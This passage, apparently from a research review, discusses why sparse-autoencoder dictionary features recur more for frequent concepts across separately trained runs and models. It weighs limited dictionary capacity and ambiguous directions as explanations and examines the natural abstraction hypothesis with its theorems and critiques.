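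Templeton and colleagues chose chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Each concept had to be a single word with few other common meanings. They gave Sonnet a short prompt ending with each concept and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote explanations of what those features responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically indicated the concept. To measure frequency, they counted how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. The count has some errors because, for example, "lead" is both an element and a verb.

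Common concepts nearly always had a feature, while very rare ones usually had none. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below the inverse of the number of live features:

| Dictionary size | Live features | Inverse of the number of live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 1.0 million | Once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | About 2.7 million | Once per 2.7 million tokens |
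| 34 million | About 12 million | Once per 12 million tokens |

The threshold was similar for all four categories. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly lined up. By this rule, a concept that appears once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

They speculate that this may be connected to Zipf's law. If the $n$th most common concept has a frequency of $c/n$, and a dictionary uses its $N$ live features for the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept with a feature has a frequency of $c/N$. Doubling the number of live features therefore halves this threshold. This explains how the threshold changes but not its exact level, which also depends on how many entries the dictionary uses to split common concepts.

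A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept that Sonnet has learned. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Several general features may together identify such a concept. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City. The dictionaries' training text was also very similar to Sonnet's, so the study can't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' text from the effect of its frequency in Sonnet's.

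Templeton and colleagues didn't retrain their dictionaries from new seeds, but the threshold suggests how limited capacity could make concepts far above it recur more often than concepts near it. Suppose a dictionary has one entry left and two concepts would reduce the loss by almost the same amount. Small differences in the starting weights could determine which concept gets the entry. Switching to the other concept later may raise the loss along the way, so training may never make the switch. A concept far above the threshold would have no close competitor and would get an entry in every run.

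If each run made this choice independently, the results for two runs would be as follows:

| Chance of a feature in one run | Both runs have it | Only one has it | Neither has it | Recurrence of a feature found in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 10% | Under 1% | 95% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | Under 1% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

Recurrence would then rise with frequency even though the language model represents every concept. But if half of the concepts at some frequency have a feature, that doesn't necessarily mean each one has a 50% chance of getting a feature in every run. The same half might get features every time because they are more useful for reconstruction, and those features would then recur perfectly. Repeating the study with several seeds would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

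If limited capacity keeps rarer concepts from being reproducible, larger dictionaries should help, as they do in Song and colleagues' synthetic model. The evidence from real activations is mixed, because the effect of dictionary size varied from layer to layer.

The threshold also fits the seed studies only loosely. Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries had 16,384 features and few dead ones, so the threshold should be near 61 firings per million tokens. Features that fire less often than this do have lower similarity, but it falls only from 0.84 to 0.74 in the adjacent frequency band. In GPT-2, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, about 30 times the inverse of the dictionary's size. These comparisons are rough, because a feature's firing rate can differ greatly from its concept's frequency, and a few frequent features can raise an average. Still, many unstable features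 seem too common for limited dictionary capacity to explain their instability.

### What ambiguous directions predict

If several sets of directions reconstruct the activations equally well, two runs can learn different sets. Individual features would then fail to recur, but the subspace they span would recur, which is what Gerasimov and colleagues found. By contrast, if a dictionary had learned its features from too few examples, we would expect the subspace to be noisy as well. If the dictionary had no room for a concept, it might leave the corresponding part of the activations unexplained.

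Ambiguity also predicts that features will still fail to recur with unlimited data, identical data and spare capacity. Ambiguity alone doesn't predict that common features will recur more than rare ones, because common features should fail to recur too if they often fire together and span few dimensions.

The number of features a dictionary can use per token helps to separate ambiguity from a shortage of examples. In a TopK dictionary with 16,384 features, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 makes the average feature fire 2.5 times as often, on 0.49% of tokens instead of 0.20%. With more examples per feature, recurrence should improve if rarity is the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues found that it got worse:

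| Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this to mean that tighter sparsity limits how much the seed can affect the dictionary. With more active features, a dictionary has more ways to build the same activation. Low variance could also explain part of the trend, because the extra features probably fire more weakly than the ones already in use.

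Another of their tests suggests that ambiguous features can sometimes be recovered. In their synthetic data, they took examples where only one unstable feature was active, subtracted the stable features, and grouped the examples by what remained. This partly recovered the true directions that the dictionaries had mixed together. A feature's direction is visible when it occurs without the others in its subspace, so how often features occur together may matter more than how often each one occurs.

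A direct test on a language model would take an unmatched feature and try to predict its activity from a few features in the other run. If the runs chose different directions in a shared subspace, a few features should be enough. In the earlier example of a plane, run A's direction at 0° is the sum of run B's directions at 60° and 300°. If the other run left the concept out, a small set of features should usually predict it poorly. The test has to limit the number of features because thousands of decoder vectors in 768 dimensions can be combined to produce almost any direction. It could wrongly suggest a shared subspace when several general features happen to identify a missing concept, as with New York City.

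*Features of SAEs are universal* describes an unknown rotation between separately trained networks. This rotation affects common and rare features alike, so it can make their recurrence rates differ only if the method for aligning the networks aligns some features better than others.

### Which studies each explanation fits

The gradient in next-token predictions is the hardest to explain as an artifact of the comparison method. Fehlauer and colleagues didn't match features or train dictionaries, and two networks that store the same information along different directions can still make identical predictions. A small network may lack the capacity to predict rare tokens well, or may see too few examples of them. Larger models became more alike again late in training while the smallest did not, which is consistent with the smallest models having too little capacity. Because the study measured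 this gradient in predictions, features may not show it.

For word embeddings, having too few examples plausibly explains why rare words are less stable, but not why some rare medical concepts were as stable as very common ones. Stability also seems to depend on how consistent a word's contexts are and on the embedding algorithm.

Explaining the dictionary studies' results probably requires both limited capacity and ambiguous directions. Limited capacity can explain why the rarest features have the fewest counterparts, but it can't easily explain why Paulo and Belrose found many common features without counterparts. Ambiguity can explain those, especially if a dictionary has spare entries for common concepts and each run divides the concepts differently. Paulo and Belrose's few most frequent features recurred in every run, which would still need a separate explanation. Perhaps each accounts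 for so much variance that every dictionary learns it in the same form.

Gurnee and colleagues' negative gradient probably arises because neurons that mix many features fire often and match poorly across networks. The mixing may plausibly result from limited capacity in the language model, rather than in a dictionary. The crosscoder result has the clearest cause in the table, because the gradient disappeared when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the loss to reduce competition for dictionary entries.

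None of these explanations accounts for what Mahner and colleagues found in image networks. Dimensions that contributed more to a network's representation were no more widely shared, so variance doesn't explain which ones recur. Every network had the same number of dimensions and saw the same photographs, so neither capacity nor the test sample explains why dimensions for food and plants recurred while many for textures didn't. Ambiguity may have lowered some scores, since repeated factorisations of a single network reproduced some dimensions poorly, but it doesn't explain why the dimensions that recurred were mostly ones that people recognise as concepts.

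## Whether the features that recur form a principled core

A principled core would be a set of features that any capable learner of the same world would find, whatever its seed, architecture or training method. It would explain why image networks of very different designs share dimensions for food and plants, and why people recognise those dimensions as concepts. But recurrence alone doesn't establish a core, because two networks can also share a feature if they learned from the same text or split it into the same tokens, and a flawed method of comparison can make features appear shared.

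### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The most developed argument for a core is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It holds that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones.

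A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, for example, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth argues that noise and chaos erase most other details before they can affect anything distant, so a learner gains little by tracking them.

Several findings fit the hypothesis. Many features recur between Pythia and Mamba despite their different architectures, and the image models with more universal dimensions also better predict activity in the macaque visual cortex. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) add that children can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests they have most of the concept before they hear the word. They also cite the success of merging separate language models, but their source is about fine-tuned models, which often share a base model and therefore many of its features.

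There is also evidence against a principled core. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviews the hypothesis and cites an experiment on networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. These networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

### Two conditions that do not mention frequency

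Wentworth and Lorell turned part of the hypothesis into theorems. They consider two learners that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different internal variables, called latents. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation. The latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so they are independent once we know its value:

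$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy. Either part alone is enough to work out the latent:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable region gives the same estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the motion of molecules in one region gives almost no further information about their motion in a distant region.

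Wentworth and Lorell proved that if one learner's latent is natural and the other learner's latent meets the mediation condition, the second latent must contain all the information in the first. This is because $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine the natural latent, so they share its information, and a mediator has to account for everything they share. They also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. If both learners have natural latents, the two latents carry the same information.

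Suppose each article in a collection is split into two halves. One article in 1,000 is about tellurium, an uncommon chemical element, and mentions it in both halves. Each half also has a 50% chance of containing a double space, independently of everything else. The halves have nothing else in common.

Whether an article is about tellurium is a natural latent because it meets two conditions. We can learn it from either half of the article, and once we know it, reading one half doesn't help us predict the other any further. Whether the first half contains a double space fails the first condition, because reading the second half gives us no evidence about it. The double space is 500 times as common as tellurium, but changing either frequency would not alter the result, because neither condition involves frequency.

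A formatting quirk could still meet the conditions if it ran through whole articles. If some typists always used double spaces and others never did, either half of an article would reveal its typist's habit. Anything consistent across the data meets the conditions, including accidents of how people produced it.

### How rarity matters when the conditions hold only approximately

Real data seldom meet the two conditions exactly. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of two observers who see the same random bit. If a fresh random bit replaces one observer's copy 1% of the time, the two observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant can be determined with certainty from each observation alone, so there is no longer an exact natural latent.

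Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow a small error, measured in bits, in each condition. Frequency then starts to matter. Suppose the tellurium variable meets the redundancy condition exactly, while another learner's latent misses the mediation condition by 0.02 bits. By their theorem, that latent leaves at most 0.02 bits of uncertainty about tellurium. How much this guarantees depends on how much uncertainty there was to begin with:

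| Share of articles about tellurium | Information the two halves share | Least share of it that the other learner must have |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 bits | 98% |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | 96% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0% |

In the last row, a learner could lack the concept and still be within the permitted error. Lowering that error to 0.002 bits would move the frequency below which this is possible from about one article in 500 to one in 7,000. The approximate theory is therefore compatible with common features recurring more than rare ones, and it implies that the shared set should extend to rarer concepts as learners improve. The frequency threshold for dictionary features in Claude 3 Sonnet similarly fell as the dictionaries grew, although that threshold came from the dictionaries and not from the language model.

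*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) suggests a way to separate a concept from its frequency. It proves that if a latent over a mixture of several kinds of object stays natural when the proportions change, it is approximately natural for each kind separately. A reader's comment on the post gives the example of a collection that is 99% red cars and 1% red apples. A latent fitted to that mixture would mostly describe cars, but one that had to work for any proportions would keep only the redness that cars and apples share.

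Even here, the guarantee is weaker for rare kinds of object. The redundancy error for one kind can be as large as the error for the whole mixture divided by that kind's share of it. If the overall error is 0.01 bits, the limit is about 0.01 bits for cars but 1 bit for apples. A useful guarantee for apples would require testing the latent on data where apples are common.

A more serious problem arises when two learners' predictions agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which two learners have different beliefs about a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a tiny probability, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to turn one set of beliefs into the other. But the first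 learner's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none.

Separately trained networks never agree exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they share concepts. The result resembles Nielsen and colleagues' proof that two models with nearly the same predictions can have very different representations. The post offers a partial remedy, a way of constructing latents that limits how much learners can differ, but the limit grows with the number of variables. Some readers replied that the example is unrealistic because two networks trained on similar data would not have such opposed beliefs.

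### What the critics dispute

Chan and colleagues think abstractions are probably natural in some sense, but they argue that the theory supports much less than the hypothesis claims. Four of their objections bear on recurring features.

One criticism is that the theory describes information and not how a network stores it. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though their input and output carry the same information. Two networks could likewise store the same natural latent in forms that no dictionary or linear map would match. Wentworth agreed with this criticism.

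Another is that the theory doesn't divide the shared information into separate concepts. Suppose each article is consistent both in whether it is about tellurium and in whether its typist uses double spaces. The natural latent is then the pair of facts. One network could store whether the article is about tellurium and whether it has double spaces. Another could store whether it is about tellurium and whether exactly one of the two facts is true. Either network's pair determines the other's, but only the first network has a feature for double spaces. GPT-2's unstable dictionary features show a similar pattern, since they share a subspace but differ in direction. The present theory implies at most a core of shared information, not a core of individual features.

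Chan and colleagues also object that the result depends on how we divide the world into variables. In the tellurium example, the redundancy condition would fail if the variables were single sentences instead of half articles, because many sentences in an article about tellurium would not mention it. Their own example is two particles that are always on the same side of a point. The particles' positions share information, but their centre of mass and separation, which describe the particles equally well, may share none. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours some divisions over others. Jenner was not convinced, because physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass.

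Finally, no theorem showed that learners would adopt natural latents. The 2025 paper doesn't prove this either, but it gives an informal argument. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two observations share, so using it would help a predictor with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that either observation can supply alone, so tracking it would help a system that has to cope with missing inputs.

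A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The weaker version is that the world contains useful abstractions that learners can find. The stronger version is that there is a single natural set of abstractions. The commenter doubts this because competing schools of science describe the same phenomena in different terms. Recurring features can form a principled core only if the stronger version is true, or if different useful sets of abstractions at least overlap substantially.

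### Features as one useful division among many

Paulo and Belrose regard dictionary features as a useful way to divide up activations, and add that each category can be divided further. If so, two dictionaries can divide activations at different levels of detail without either having the true features, just as one map can show counties and another towns.

Leask and colleagues made a similar case in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), arguing that a dictionary's features are neither indivisible nor a complete list. They trained a second dictionary on the decoder vectors of the first and found that many features could be broken into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They also moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these improved the reconstruction, so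 the smaller dictionaries had been missing information.

The same work also shows that a feature can recur without being canonical. According to Paulo and Belrose, Leask and colleagues, among others, found that more than 90% of features recurred between dictionaries for GPT-2, using L1 dictionaries smaller than Paulo and Belrose's own. A feature for Einstein could appear in every run and still be a combination of simpler features. High agreement may only show that one dictionary size and one sparsity penalty tend to produce features at a particular level of detail.

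Paulo and Belrose also suggest that different runs could approximate the same curved feature with different sets of directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest the same for shapes such as the circle of weekdays. All the runs would then share the shape even if they had no directions in common.

### How far better methods could close the gap

Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may be impossible on real data, but they argue that researchers have stopped pursuing agreement too soon. Their strongest argument is that the choice of dictionary and training settings partly caused the low overlap in earlier work, since their TopK dictionaries agreed fairly well without anything forcing them to. In their artificial data, runs also agreed more when the dictionaries recovered the true features better, so they treat low agreement as a warning that a dictionary hasn't found the true features.

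The last step is less secure for real networks. The artificial data are sparse sums of fixed directions, so a correct list of directions exists by construction. If a language model's activations have no such list, a dictionary can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

Consistency is also easy to produce artificially. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same list of features would have perfect agreement between runs. Song and colleagues describe two less extreme methods. One trains two dictionaries at once and pushes them to agree, but they object that this doesn't address why dictionaries disagree. The other restricts the geometry of the features, which they say may limit what the dictionary can represent.

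The starting weights can have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched dictionary features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They later learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the collection the study used had started from the same random seed, and concluded that the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

The two groups disagree partly about aims. Song and colleagues argue that even a merely useful set of features is more useful if it is stable, because researchers can then reuse each other's interpretations. That is a good reason to improve agreement, whether or not the features form a core.

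### A direction that recurred without a meaning

Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) reports one of the clearest examples of recurrence without an evident meaning. Nanda trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on the neurons of a small one-layer language model. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing all of these rare features lowered the dictionary's score for preserving the model's predictions only from 92% to 91%.

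The ultra-rare features had almost the same encoder vector, and 97.5% of these vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. One input activated 95% of the features. But their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions.

Nanda then trained a second dictionary on the same model from a new seed. It also developed a group of ultra-rare features, and the average encoder vectors of the two groups had a cosine similarity of 0.96, far too high to be a coincidence. Nanda could not work out what the shared direction meant. The texts that activated it most had no clear pattern, and it didn't correspond to a few neurons or to the average activation.

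A reader suggested that these features were dying. When a feature is of no use, training pushes it to fire as rarely as possible. The best way to do this is to use a direction in which nearly all the activations lie on one side of a boundary, so training would push every dying feature toward the same direction. This would explain why the direction returned with a new seed and why it had no meaning. It would also explain why the rare features gathered around a different direction when Nanda prevented the dictionary from using the first. Nanda found the explanation persuasive, but neither of them tested it directly.

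If the explanation is right, the direction reflects a real property of the network's activations, but it is not a concept the network uses. How often these features appear to recur also depends heavily on the matching rule. If we compared only encoder vectors, they would recur almost perfectly, and the frequency gradient could turn negative. But most of the dictionary studies compare decoder vectors, and by that measure these features would probably be among the least reproducible.

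Shared training choices can produce similar artefacts in separate networks. The single-token features that match closely between Pythia and Mamba may be an example, because both models split text into the same tokens. A feature for a fragment such as "ptions" exists only because the tokenizer produces that fragment, so it could recur in every model that uses that tokenizer but in no others. A shared architecture can also produce similar artefacts, as the dimensions shared by untrained image networks show.

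### Changing frequency while keeping the content fixed

Most studies compare common features with rare ones, but these differ in much more than frequency. Commas, for example, are also simpler than chemical elements and occur in more varied contexts. A better experiment would vary only how often a concept occurs.

Lampinen and colleagues took this approach in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained networks to compute several features of artificial inputs, giving each feature a similar role in the task while varying its other properties. Features that were simpler, or that a network learned earlier, accounted for more of the variance in its activations, even when the network computed all of them equally well. The distribution of the features over the inputs also affected how much variance each accounted for.

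These results concern how strongly a network represents a feature, not whether other networks have it. But they suggest that common features could have higher measured recurrence without being more fundamental. If networks learn common features earlier and represent them more strongly, those features will be easier to recover and match, even if every network also has the rare ones.

Song and colleagues' simulations come closer to a direct test. They drew all the true features at random from the same distribution, so the groups differed only in frequency. Frequency must therefore have caused the better recovery of common groups, at least when the dictionary was too small to hold every feature. The larger simulation, which compared runs with each other, is weaker evidence because it defines a pair's frequency in a way that introduces the same bias as in their Pythia results.

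The simulations test only the dictionary, because they contain no neural network that could learn or miss a concept. In a more realistic design, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trains feature-finding methods on a language model's activations. It generates the English input sentences from an artificial grammar, so the concepts in each sentence are known. The experiment varies how strongly pairs of concepts are correlated and checks whether each method recovers the separate concepts or a mixture. The same design could instead vary how often each concept occurs.

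Researchers could test whether frequency causes features to recur across networks by choosing two concepts that people write about in similar ways, such as two metals, and swapping their names in most of the training text. One version of the text would mention the first metal 10,000 times and the second 100 times, and the other version would reverse the numbers. They would train several networks on each version from different seeds, and several dictionaries on each network to measure the noise ceiling. If features for the more frequently mentioned metal recurred more in both versions, frequency would be responsible. If features for the same metal recurred more in both versions, some other property of the concept would be responsible.

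### What each view predicts as data and capacity grow

The three views make different predictions about what happens next:

| View | With more training data | With more capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring features reflect the world | Rare concepts with consistent evidence catch up with common ones | Larger networks share rarer concepts as well |
| Features are one useful division among many | Agreement on individual features stops rising short of 100% | Larger dictionaries have more ways to divide the same activations |
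| Better methods would find the shared features | Agreement keeps rising if the dictionary has suitable settings | Agreement improves until the dictionary has about as many entries as there are features, then falls |

If the first view is right, enough data and capacity should largely remove the frequency gradient for natural concepts, and quirks that are common in one text collection but absent from others should stop recurring when the training text changes. If the second is right, the gradient might persist or change direction, depending on how each run divides common and rare concepts. If the third is right, improving the dictionary should remove much of the gradient, even without any change to the network.

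Existing results don't settle the question. The floor on unstable features in GPT-2 fits the second view, although those features lie in a shared subspace. Larger language models have more matched neurons, which fits the first view, but these make up a smaller proportion of all neurons.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) adds a more specific prediction to the first view. It considers two observers who see the same scene from different positions, so some features look nearly the same to both and others overlap only slightly. As the overlap weakens, the best shared description should drop whole features one at a time, starting with those that overlap least, instead of gradually blurring all of them. The post suggests testing this on the representations that neural networks learn. If the prediction holds there, a feature's recurrence should be better predicted by how consistently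 different parts of the data reveal it than by how often it occurs.
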